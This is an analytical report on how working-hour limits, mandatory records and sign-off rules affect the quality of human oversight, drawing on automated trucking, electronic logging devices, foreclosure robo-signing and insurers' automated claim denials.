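FMCSA said it did not know how each arrangement would affect workload, fatigue and distraction, and that any of them might be better or worse than ordinary driving. The study's *Supporting Statement B* (2024) sets out a plan to recruit the first 88 eligible drivers to volunteer, so that about 80 would finish. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which was to run the study, had announced a four-year project with Pronto in 2020 on how to bring automated trucks into existing fleets.

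The proposal suggests that the regulator took the idea of relaxing limits on drivers' hours seriously, though it doesn't show that doing so would be safe. A simulator can compare fatigue across the four roles, but people may behave differently when a mistake can't hurt anyone, as radiologists do in experiments. A study would also have to follow drivers past their eleventh hour to support a shift longer than the current one.

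VTTI's *Trucking Fleet Concept of Operations for Automated Driving System-equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2024) lists as a benefit of automation that some freight would no longer depend on drivers' hours, which would speed up deliveries and keep expensive trucks in use for longer. This is a straightforward gain if nobody needs to watch the truck, but the limit on hours still has a purpose if somebody does, so it matters whether the law applies the limit to that person.

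### Does monitoring count as driving?

The BUILD America 250 Act of 2026, a five-year transport funding bill in Congress worth about $580 billion, would create the first federal framework for automated trucks. It would count any time a person spends monitoring such a truck as driving time under the hours-of-service rules, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

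Viscelli's forecast of very long shifts in self-driving trucks depended on whether time spent monitoring counts as driving. A driver might handle three hours of local roads by hand and monitor the truck for eight hours on the highway. Under the bill, those 11 hours would reach the day's limit. If the highway hours counted as rest, the driver would still have eight hours of driving left. Current rules already treat time at the controls of a truck in operation as driving, so the bill would matter most for people who monitor remotely, such as from an office. It would also be harder to enforce there, because a truck's electronic log doesn't record a remote employee's work.

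The bill would also bar the Department of Transportation from exempting remote or fallback drivers from the standards for commercial drivers. (A fallback driver sits in the cab, ready to take over when the system asks.) That would seem to rule out requests like Pronto's for people supervising self-driving trucks. It would not have stopped Pronto's own request, because the framework covers only self-driving trucks and Copilot was a driver-assistance system. The hours limits could still change, since the bill would have a committee recommend updates to them for remote and fallback drivers.

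Published accounts disagree on whether the bill would limit the number of trucks per person. Cannon (2026), in *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks is working its way through*, writes that the bill requires the department to set a maximum for each remote assistant or dispatcher. Peters and colleagues instead write that the new committee would advise on the number a person "may be responsible for without reducing the level of public safety", quoting the bill. Their account is more likely to be right, because the section-by-section summary from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also describes a body that makes recommendations and does not mention a cap. Cannon was describing the text released before the House committee amended and approved the bill, which might explain the difference.

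A recommendation isn't binding until the department turns it into a rule. According to Cannon, the advisory committee would have 18 members, including makers of automated systems, trucking companies and labour organisations. These groups would have different reasons for preferring a high or a low number.

None of this is law. Peters and colleagues report in their headline that the House passed the framework, but their text describes a vote in committee. The official record (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2026) shows that the committee approved the bill in May by 62 votes to 2 and sent it to the House. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, wrote on 6 November that the full House had never debated or voted on it and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January. Davis writes for an advocacy group that opposes the bill, but fewer than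 20 working days remained, which supports the forecast. *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026) reports that Congress had extended the existing transport programmes only to 11 December.

A bill that hasn't become law when a Congress ends has to be reintroduced. This one may well return, because Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to chair the House committee from January, wants to use it as the starting point for negotiations. One of the other drafts, a July 2025 text from Representative Fong's office, would make clear that the hours rules do not apply to an automated system, or to a truck that drives itself with no human driver on board. That makes sense for software, which doesn't get tired, but the hours of a person who supervises the truck remotely would need a separate rule.

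FMCSA may already have the power to limit remote assistants' hours. Its notice in the Federal Register (2023) cites a statute that lets the government set maximum hours for a trucking company's "employees", a broader term than "drivers". In the same consultation, Heavy Duty Trucking reports, FMCSA asked whether it should limit the hours of remote assistants or the number of vehicles each one handles. More than three years later, it had not proposed either limit. Lockridge (2026) found in *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* that the agency had scheduled a proposed rule on automated trucks for August 2026 but had not published it by early September.

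### Cars per remote assistant

Companies that run driverless cars and trucks employ people whom a vehicle can contact when it cannot determine how to proceed. People disagree about whether these employees supervise the vehicles. In replies published by Senator Markey's office, the trucking company Aurora writes that its specialists cannot drive its trucks remotely, and that the automated system alone decides how to carry out a suggestion safely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers, because dispatchers actively monitor a flight throughout.

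If this is accurate, the car acts without approval most of the time and nobody has to watch it continuously, so a remote assistant is not a human in the loop and not quite a human on the loop. One person can then look after many more cars. But the arrangement depends on the car detecting when it needs help, and it won't request help if it is wrong with high confidence. It is also unclear how the BUILD America provision would apply, because a company might argue that staff who only answer requests are not "monitoring" and that their hours don't count as driving time.

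Published staffing figures are sparse and hard to compare. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven operators to ask about their remote staff. Waymo replied that it had 70 remote assistance agents, about half of them in the Philippines, according to Futurism, which notes that Waymo did not say how often they have to intervene. The number of cars per agent depends on the size of the fleet and how many agents work at once. For every thousand cars on the road, each agent would have about 14 cars if all 70 were on duty at once, or about 43 if 70 were the whole payroll and a third of them worked at any one time.

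Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, gave figures that allow a better estimate. It said in 2023 that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that a car was receiving help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. The average workload follows from these two numbers:

**share of an assistant's time in use = number of cars × share of time each car needs help**

With 15 cars that each need help 2 per cent of the time, the assistant is busy for 30 per cent of the shift, and with 20 cars that each need it 4 per cent of the time, for 80 per cent. If the cars need help independently of one another, the chance that at least two need it at the same moment rises from about 4 per cent to 19 per cent. Another assistant can take the second call if one is free.

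That last condition can fail, because cars in the same city often have the same problem at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at traffic lights that had gone dark. Waymo acknowledged that the requests created a backlog and that slow responses added to congestion. A ratio of cars to staff that works on a normal day may be far too high when many cars need help at the same time.

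Under the formula, better cars can also justify more cars per assistant. If the share of time that each car needs help falls from 4 to 2 per cent, an assistant can take 40 cars instead of 20 and be no busier than before. Raising the caseload this way is legitimate, provided that the company has measured the improvement and the remaining requests are not harder or slower to resolve. A fixed maximum number of cars would be too strict for a reliable system and too generous for a poor one, though an inspector could check it by counting cars.

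Heavy Duty Trucking describes draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles that would require remote drivers and assistants to have the right class of licence, a clean driving record and training. Manufacturers would have to set a maximum number of vehicles for remote staff and explain it to the department, which would then have a figure on record that it could question. But a manufacturer that also operates the cars would be choosing its own limit, and every additional car per assistant would save it money.

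MITRE (2025), a non-profit organisation that advises the US government, is more cautious and recommends that operations centres treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence to do otherwise. A company following this guidance would have to justify a higher ratio before adopting it, much as FMCSA required Pronto to justify the longer day.

Driverless fleets run at night, so supervisors' hours matter as well as the number of vehicles each one oversees. The BUILD America bill would require the remote staff of automated trucks to be in the United States. This would help with licensing and inspection, but it could also mean more night shifts. Two in the morning in Arizona, where Waymo has one of its centres, is five in the afternoon in Manila. A company with staff in both places could have rested people on duty at all hours without anyone working through the night.

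### One pilot in the cruise

Aviation has considered smaller crews rather than a longer legal limit on shifts. On the longest flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that pilots can take turns resting while two stay at the controls. A proposal known as extended minimum-crew operations would let one pilot rest during the cruise, when the autopilot does most of the flying, while the other stayed at the controls. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Two pilots could then cover some flights that now need three.

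This resembles the team of driver and automated truck, because automation creates the rest period that makes a long shift possible. But nobody has to stay awake in a Level 4 truck on a suitable highway, while the remaining pilot in the aircraft has to watch reliable automation alone for hours, with little to do.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned research on the proposal and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, one pilot in the cruise could not be shown to be as safe as two. If a lone pilot falls ill or becomes drowsy, no colleague is there to notice, and nobody cross-checks their actions. The resting pilot can come back to help, but people just woken from deep sleep may think slowly for some minutes, and an emergency may not allow that much time.

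The same weakness affects any plan that uses a resting person as the backup, including a truck driver in the sleeper berth. An employer may count the same hours as rest, because the person is usually asleep, and as cover, because the person can be woken. A rule on hours has to specify whether they count as rest or cover.

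## Do mandatory records keep working hours honest?

A limit on working hours is only useful if someone can find out how long a person worked. American truck drivers used to record their own hours in paper logbooks, which were so often false that people called them "comic books", as Lockridge (2026) recalls in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*. Since December 2017, most interstate drivers have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the truck's engine and records driving time automatically. The switch is a good test of mandatory records because the government left the limits on hours unchanged.

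### From the logbook to the engine

Truck drivers using paper logs recorded when they drove, did other work and rested. A driver who drove an hour too long could write down an hour less, and an inspector would notice only if something else, such as a fuel receipt, contradicted the log. "We drove what we had to do to get it there," a trucker with three decades of experience says in FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

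An electronic logging device uses data from the engine and a satellite receiver, so it starts counting driving time when the truck moves, even if the driver doesn't want it to. The federal specification also covers location accuracy and data integrity, according to FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters*. Devices must number each entry and add a checksum, a value computed from the data that no longer matches if someone alters the data.

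Engine data show that the truck moved, but not who was driving. The driver identifies himself by logging in, and he must enter what he does while the truck is parked. If he spends three hours unloading and records them as rest, his entry will still be consistent with the engine data.

### Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving

The Department of Transportation predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. To see what actually happened, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, compared trucking companies (carriers) of different sizes before and after it took effect. Eight of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. Small carriers had mostly waited until they had to. If the weather, the economy and other influences affected both groups alike, the effect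 of the mandate is the difference between their changes:

**effect = change at small carriers − change at large carriers**

The data covered about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. According to the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop worked, firms with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations after the mandate but 26 per cent more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small carriers did not fall, and may have risen.

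The researchers gave some of their raw figures in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* in MHL News. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log, in 10.6 per cent of inspections of independent owner-operators. The rate fell to 8.0 per cent in the mandate's first months, when enforcement was light, and to 6.0 per cent after strict enforcement began in April 2018. Between roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018, the owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 to 356 a week, an increase of over 43 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent at the large carriers. Their weekly crashes rose by 11.6 per cent, while those of the large carriers fell slightly.

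Scott and colleagues explain the rise in unsafe driving as what criminologists call offence displacement, in which people who are watched more closely in one respect break other rules instead. The device limited drivers' hours, but most drivers were still paid by the mile. Those who had earned extra by working past the limit now had to cover more miles in each legal hour to keep up their income.

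FreightWaves describes a working day for Lisa and Lee Schmitt, a couple who drive together and are paid only by the mile. They came on duty at nine in the morning to collect a load of eggs, but a repair and slow loading kept them at the warehouse until two. They had to stop driving by eleven that night, and the trip took about six hours. They arrived with time to spare, but heavy traffic could have left them half an hour short, and they might then have missed the next morning's delivery appointment. Before 2018 they might have just changed the log. Balthrop told Lockridge (2022), for *ELD Mandate*, that a device showing a driver how many minutes are left gives him a reason to "rush a little bit more".

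A reviewer who gets a bonus for every hundred decisions could respond to a strictly recorded eight-hour day in the same way, by spending less time on each application, and her time record would still be accurate.

### How far to trust the result

The comparison is reliable only if large and small carriers faced the same conditions apart from the mandate. That is doubtful, because 2018 was a boom year for American freight, and small firms may have taken on more of the urgent, well-paid loads that give drivers a reason to hurry. Scott and colleagues controlled for total freight volume, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, and still found no improvement in small carriers' crashes. But total volume doesn't show who carried the extra freight. The comparison group also had only eight companies, so anything else those companies changed that year could affect the result.

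The data end five months after strict enforcement began, and the researchers conclude only that the mandate did not "immediately" achieve its goal. Officials predicted 1,844 fewer crashes a year, or about 35 a week nationwide. A reduction of that size would be hard to detect among ordinary changes in weather and traffic, so it could exist even though the study found no benefit. Some critics wanted to count only crashes caused by fatigue. Balthrop replied that these are difficult to measure, and that violations are a less noisy sign of how people drive than crashes are.

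Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, found the opposite trend in speeding. He told the trade magazine CCJ that violations across the industry dropped dramatically in the eight months after April 2018, compared with the eight months before. This doesn't refute the study, because his earlier period includes more than three months in which the mandate already applied, and he looked at the whole industry rather than at small carriers. He did not dispute the study's finding on crashes.

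His explanation is that carriers often buy the logging device as part of a system that also reports a truck's speed to the office, and drivers slow down when they know managers can see it. An owner-operator has no employer monitoring his speed. So both findings could be right, with the devices reducing speeding where an employer wants less of it and increasing it where the driver's income depends on making up time.

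An earlier study by Hickman, Guo and colleagues (2016), *An observational study of the safety benefits of electronic logging devices*, was more favourable to the devices. It used records from 11 carriers whose trucks had driven 15.6 billion miles. Trucks with the devices had 53 per cent fewer violations of driving limits and 11.7 per cent fewer crashes than trucks without them, after adjustment for the carrier, the year, the type of route and other safety equipment.

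But these were mostly large carriers that had chosen to install the devices, and Hickman and colleagues warn that they may not represent the industry. If the devices prevent crashes by keeping tired people off the road, they should most reduce the crashes that drivers could have prevented. Those fell by only 5.1 per cent, so the other crashes must have fallen by more than the overall 11.7 per cent. This suggests that the trucks with devices differed in some other way, such as the roads they used.

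In both studies, recorded hours violations fell by around half. The regulator's figures show a similar drop. The share of inspections with at least one hours violation fell from 1.19 per cent in December 2017 to 0.52 per cent in November 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. However, inspectors find many of these violations by reading the log, so if a company falsifies a log well enough, the inspection counts as evidence of compliance.

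### An invented co-driver

At 1:36 a.m. on 16 December 2022, a Triton Logistics truck hit the back of a bus near Williamsburg, Virginia, killing three bus passengers. The truck was doing at least 65 miles an hour on cruise control while the bus was doing 20 to 25, and the truck driver did not brake. *Rear-End Collision Between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus* (2024), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concluded that he failed to react because he was exhausted from too much driving and too little opportunity to sleep. The bus's unusually low speed made the crash more severe.

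The truck had an electronic logging device, and its record looked legal because it split the driving between the real driver and an invented co-driver. According to FreightWaves' reconstruction, a driver who reached his limit phoned Triton's hours-of-service department in Lithuania, where staff logged him out and logged in the fake co-driver. He could then drive for another 11 hours. The company coached drivers to tell inspectors that they had just dropped off their co-driver at a truck stop because of a family emergency.

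In the week before the crash, the driver was on duty for about 75 hours. He broke the daily driving limit three times, the limit on the length of the working day four times, and the weekly limit once. The man whose name Triton used for the co-driver had lost his job there eight days before the crash. Land Line quotes the NTSB's finding that he had never met the driver or been in the truck.

Triton falsified only the name of the person driving. It didn't need to alter the engine data, because the truck really had moved at the recorded times. NTSB investigators got closer to the truth by comparing the log with evidence Triton did not control. They estimated when the driver could have slept by looking for periods when the log had him off duty and his phone was inactive.

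The NTSB recommended that logging devices keep an audit log, a separate record of who created or changed a driver's login and when. With such a log, an inspector could have seen that someone in an office had switched drivers during a trip. FMCSA, the trucking regulator, fined Triton $36,170, which FreightWaves compares to the price of the truck. A fine of this size is unlikely to deter a carrier that can gain more than that by running trucks beyond the legal hours and expects investigators to look closely only after a fatal crash.

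### Who checks the recorder?

The makers of logging devices can have an interest in helping their customers cheat. Since 2016 they have certified their own products, and FMCSA did not test a device before adding it to the official list. A carrier that wanted to exceed the limits could choose a supplier willing to alter its logs. In Lockridge (2025), *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*, a roadside inspection specialist says that tampered devices "usually look perfect", and that some suppliers also alter the shipping papers to match. In Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*, the same specialist describes a case in which the papers had not been altered. A fuel receipt and a shipping document showed that a driver was in Fargo, North Dakota, on New Year's Day, while his log showed him in Santa Fe, New Mexico.

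In December 2025 FMCSA announced an overhaul of the approval process. Its staff now check a supplier's contact details, specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with earlier ones, including those for devices it has removed. The comparison matters because, according to one carrier's owner, suppliers that lost their registration would copy their code and start a new company the following week. But FMCSA still doesn't test the devices, and the overhaul didn't add the audit log the NTSB had asked for.

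Roadside inspectors have become stricter too. New criteria from the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of the agencies that inspect trucks, took effect on 1 April 2026. According to Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026), inspectors now take a driver off the road if tampering with the log prevents them from working out when he last drove and rested. The driver then has to stop for ten hours. These are the inspectors' shared criteria, not a new federal regulation. They make sense because an inspector who can't tell when a driver last slept has no reason to assume that he is rested.

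In November 2026 FMCSA removed 133 devices from its list, the most it had ever removed at once. Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, reports that, according to the agency, some suppliers let carriers phone a support line to have driving time erased while the truck was on the road, and others uploaded false logs during an inspection. Lockridge also describes logs that had trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour. At that speed, an eight-hour drive at 65 miles an hour would be recorded as taking four.

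It is hard to say how common this is. FreightWaves reports that inspectors encounter such fraud "every shift, at least once or twice", but doesn't say how many trucks they inspect in a shift. A record number of removals may also reflect stricter enforcement rather than more cheating. Carriers cited for tampering had a 56 per cent higher rate of reportable crashes, according to an analysis by the inspectors' alliance. False logs didn't necessarily cause the additional crashes, because a company that fakes its logs may well also neglect its brakes.

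The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, now wants independent organisations to certify the devices, as they do in Canada. Certification would make it harder to sell a device with a hidden way to edit logs. It might not have stopped Triton, whose staff could enter a false name in a device that otherwise worked as specified.

### Hours that people report themselves

Most employees don't work with an engine that can record their hours. Trainee doctors in American hospitals usually report their own, and in anonymous surveys a considerable number have admitted to reporting fewer than they worked. Reporting too many breaches of the limits may get the training programme into trouble with its accreditor, and trainees need that accreditation for their own careers. A trainee who stays late may also have to explain why she couldn't finish on time. Under-reporting therefore protects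 both the hospital and the trainee, while making it look to the regulator as if the limits are being followed.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in May 2019 that member states must require employers to measure how long each employee works each day. A Spanish trade union had brought the case against Deutsche Bank, whose software in Spain recorded whole days of absence but not hours worked. The court held that employers need an "objective, reliable and accessible" system. Without one, workers would find it very difficult to prove that they had worked too long, and they might be afraid to try because they are the weaker party in the employment relationship. The ruling leaves the form of the system to national law.

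The ruling should help a reviewer in the EU who works longer than the law allows. The recruitment agency from the earlier examples would have to keep a daily record of her hours, which a labour inspector could compare with the legal limits. But the ruling covers only working time, so the record doesn't have to show how much of the day she spent on review or how many applications she approved. The record can also be false, as the trainees' reports were, if she logs out at five and keeps working from home.

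### What an AI system's log would show

Three articles of the AI Act cover logs. Like the Act's oversight duties, they do not apply yet. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and let the provider and deployer monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. None of the three articles requires the logs to record the reviewer's hours, the length of her queue or the time she spent on an item.

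Remote biometric identification systems are a partial exception. Article 12 requires their logs to show when each use began and ended, and to identify the people who verified the result. An inspector could use these logs to count how many matches each person verified in a day, but not to find out how long that person had been at work when verifying them.

An inspector could learn more by combining records. The agency's time record might show that its reviewer worked eight hours one day, and the AI agent's log might show that she approved 360 proposals that day. She would have had at most 80 seconds for each on average, which would be strong evidence of rubber-stamp review if a proper check takes three minutes. But the first record is kept for working-time law and the second for the AI Act, and neither law requires anyone to combine them.

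Most approval software probably stores more than the Act requires, such as the account that approved each action and the time of the click. If a reviewer handles one file at a time and clicks "approve" every 20 seconds, she can't have spent three minutes on any of them. But three minutes between clicks may mean that she read the file carefully or that she answered an email with the file open. A click records when a review ended but not whether the reviewer paid attention, whereas an engine log measures driving, which is what the hours rules limit.

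Reviewers' records would also be vulnerable to Triton's kind of fraud. Suppose one person approves 360 applications in a twelve-hour shift and switches to a colleague's account halfway through. The approvals are real, but the log credits half of them to the colleague, so it shows two people who each worked six hours and approved 180. An audit log of account changes would make this riskier if the employer couldn't edit it. But in recruitment, there might never be an event like the Virginia crash to prompt an investigation.

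Better records can also be used to monitor the people they are meant to protect. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the logging mandate became the basis for wider surveillance in trucking, because companies that had to buy the devices could then use them to monitor much else. Similarly, a log of how long a reviewer spends on each file could show an inspector that she has too little time, but her manager could also use it to see which of her colleagues is faster.

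## How much review takes place when a person must sign every decision?

Sworn testimony and internal documents show how quickly some people signed off on decisions in American mortgage lending and health insurance. In both industries, a named person had to take responsibility for each decision, and the employer chose how many that person would sign.

### Foreclosure affidavits

A lender must go to court to take a borrower's home in 23 US states and jurisdictions, according to *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at HUD, the federal housing department. The lender often files an affidavit in which an employee swears from personal knowledge that the lender holds the mortgage and the borrower is behind on payments. Judges routinely decide these cases on the documents, without a trial, so the employee may be the last person to check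 the facts.

Around 2010, borrowers' lawyers discovered that some employees were signing documents without checking them, a practice known as robo-signing. The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan of the mortgage company GMAC. In the Maine District Court's *Deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and that he might have signed 10,000 the previous December. He received about 400 requests a day, which left 72 seconds for each over eight hours. He compared the main figures with those in GMAC's computer system, but he did not read the other paragraphs, check that the exhibits were attached or sign in front of a notary, who is supposed to witness the signature.

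Stephan also estimated that an affidavit for a judgment without trial took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take over 33 hours. Both figures can be right only if most of the 400 were other documents, such as deeds, that he signed much faster. GMAC did not tie his pay to volume, so he wasn't rushing to earn a bonus. He was the only authorised signer in a team of 15 and had a steady flow of documents to sign.

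At Wells Fargo, some signers admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day, or one every 48 seconds over an eight-hour day. Most checked only that their name was typed correctly. The bank gave them the title "vice president of loan documentation" solely so that they could sign. One had worked in a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. Notaries should have provided a second check, but some notarised up to 1,000 documents a day and routinely did not see anyone sign them.

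Signers told senior managers that they could not handle the workload. The managers instead cut the processing time, which had been five to seven days, to one or two. An email in March 2008 told staff to sign each morning's documents by noon and encouraged them to set aside 30 minutes for it. Signers often had more than 100 affidavits, so 30 minutes would have allowed less than 18 seconds for each.

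To find out how many people the work needed, one middle manager and her staff began a two-week trial in which they read and verified every affidavit before signing it. They could do the checks, but not at the speed the bank wanted, and a backlog built up within days. Senior managers told her to stop and go back to signing affidavits unread.

The bank had no chance to comment on a draft of these findings, but they rest largely on interviews with its own employees, some of whom spoke with its lawyers in the room. The findings are strong evidence of neglect, since the auditors found that nobody had properly verified the affidavits for any of the 21 loans they sampled. They are weaker evidence of error, because the auditors did not report how many affidavits contained false figures. GMAC said in a statement published in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*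 that it believed its affidavits were factually accurate and that its review so far had found no misstatements. Most of the affidavits may have been accurate, since a borrower who has paid nothing for a year is in default whether or not anyone reads the file. But when the company has recorded a borrower's payment wrongly, signing the affidavit unread does nothing to protect that borrower.

### What the 2012 settlement required

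In February 2012 the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with Bank of America, Wells Fargo and three other mortgage companies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Judgment* (2012) sets the terms for Bank of America, which did not admit the allegations. Signers had to review reliable evidence of the default themselves. The bank had to employ enough people and give them "reasonable time to prepare, verify, and execute" the documents. It could not pay for volume in a way that encouraged undue haste. Employees independent of the signers had to check a statistically valid sample of the documents against the underlying records at least once a quarter.

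Unlike the EU's AI Act, the settlement's terms cover the signer's time. The clause on reasonable time would have made a difference for Stephan, but the ban on paying by volume would not. The staffing clauses set no number of minutes or documents, so a bank and its monitor could disagree about what was reasonable. An inspector could resolve that disagreement by repeating the Wells Fargo manager's trial and letting it finish. The obligations expired after three and a half years.

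### 1.2 seconds per denial

Many American states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it, and doctors signed the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

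Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, that reviews happen after treatment so nobody is denied care, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Former employees confirmed that doctors used the system to reject claims quickly, though it is unclear what share of the claims it processed were approved.

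The system also changed which claims Cigna denied. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so paying for a cheap test made more sense than denying it. Once a denial cost almost nothing, small claims became worth rejecting. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. The expense of a proper review had unintentionally protected these patients.

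Cigna also tracked its doctors' speed in other work. Its dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. A former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues objecting that they could not do the job well in that time. Even at four minutes each, reviewing the 300,000 batch denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or nearly 60 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the executive who oversaw the design of PXDX, said that reviewing every rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

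Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023. They accuse it of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that Cigna was still defending the case in September 2026.

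### A target for agreeing with the machine

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The families of two patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors to deny care. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year until he died. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes the tool's maker, has said that the tool is not used to make coverage decisions, as Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

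The main issue here is a performance target rather than time pressure. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes internal documents reported earlier by STAT. According to those documents, the tool's maker set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. An employee with such a target may have plenty of time to read the file and still have a strong reason to agree with the tool, so a limit on caseload would not help.

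The plaintiffs say that 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned, a figure that news reports often give as the tool's error rate. They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nothing would be known about the other 9,980. People probably appeal when they have a good case, so the true error rate is likely to be lower than 90 per cent, but it can't be calculated from the appeals alone.

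Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but the case survived on the narrow ground that UnitedHealth may have broken its contract, because its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, required the company to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended how long care should last, but not the tool's source code. The order does not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

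The two sides were still gathering evidence that autumn. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), dated 1 September, let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. So the court had not yet ruled on whether the company broke its promise, or on how much a doctor must do before an insurer can say that a doctor made the decision.

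### State laws on insurance denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Texas, Maryland and Nebraska passed laws in 2025 that also restrict automated denials. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

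None of the five laws limits how many denials a doctor may sign in a day or sets a minimum time for each. Arizona's wording should rule out signing 50 denials with one click. But a doctor who signed them one at a time, spending five seconds on each, could claim to have reviewed them individually, and a regulator would have to prove that the doctor had used no judgement. California sets deadlines for insurers' decisions, which protect patients from delay but give an insurer with too few doctors a reason to rush its doctors. Federal law governs Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans at issue in the UnitedHealth case, so state laws mostly do not apply to those plans.

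### Fair and unfair recommendations

People may approve bad recommendations even when they consider each case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

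The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions. The choice of system therefore helped applicants more than human oversight did. The experiment compared AI systems rather than workloads, so it can't show whether more time would have helped.

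The researchers then interviewed some of the participants and held workshops with them. Participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. The interviewees had volunteered, so they may not represent the whole group. But their answers suggest that even a careful reviewer may look for the wrong thing. For example, a recruiter may check whether a candidate will suit the client but not whether the system treats women worse than men.

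### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them rely on people to tell good algorithmic advice from bad and correct the bad, which research suggests people cannot do.

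His second objection is that these policies make flawed tools easier to adopt. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can reassure its critics by promising that a human will make the final decision, even though nobody has tested whether the human catches the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who approved the decision, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also relied on human discretion in 2016, when it allowed judges to consult a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, partly because they remained free to disagree with it.

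Ben Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, as the trucking regulator did with Pronto.

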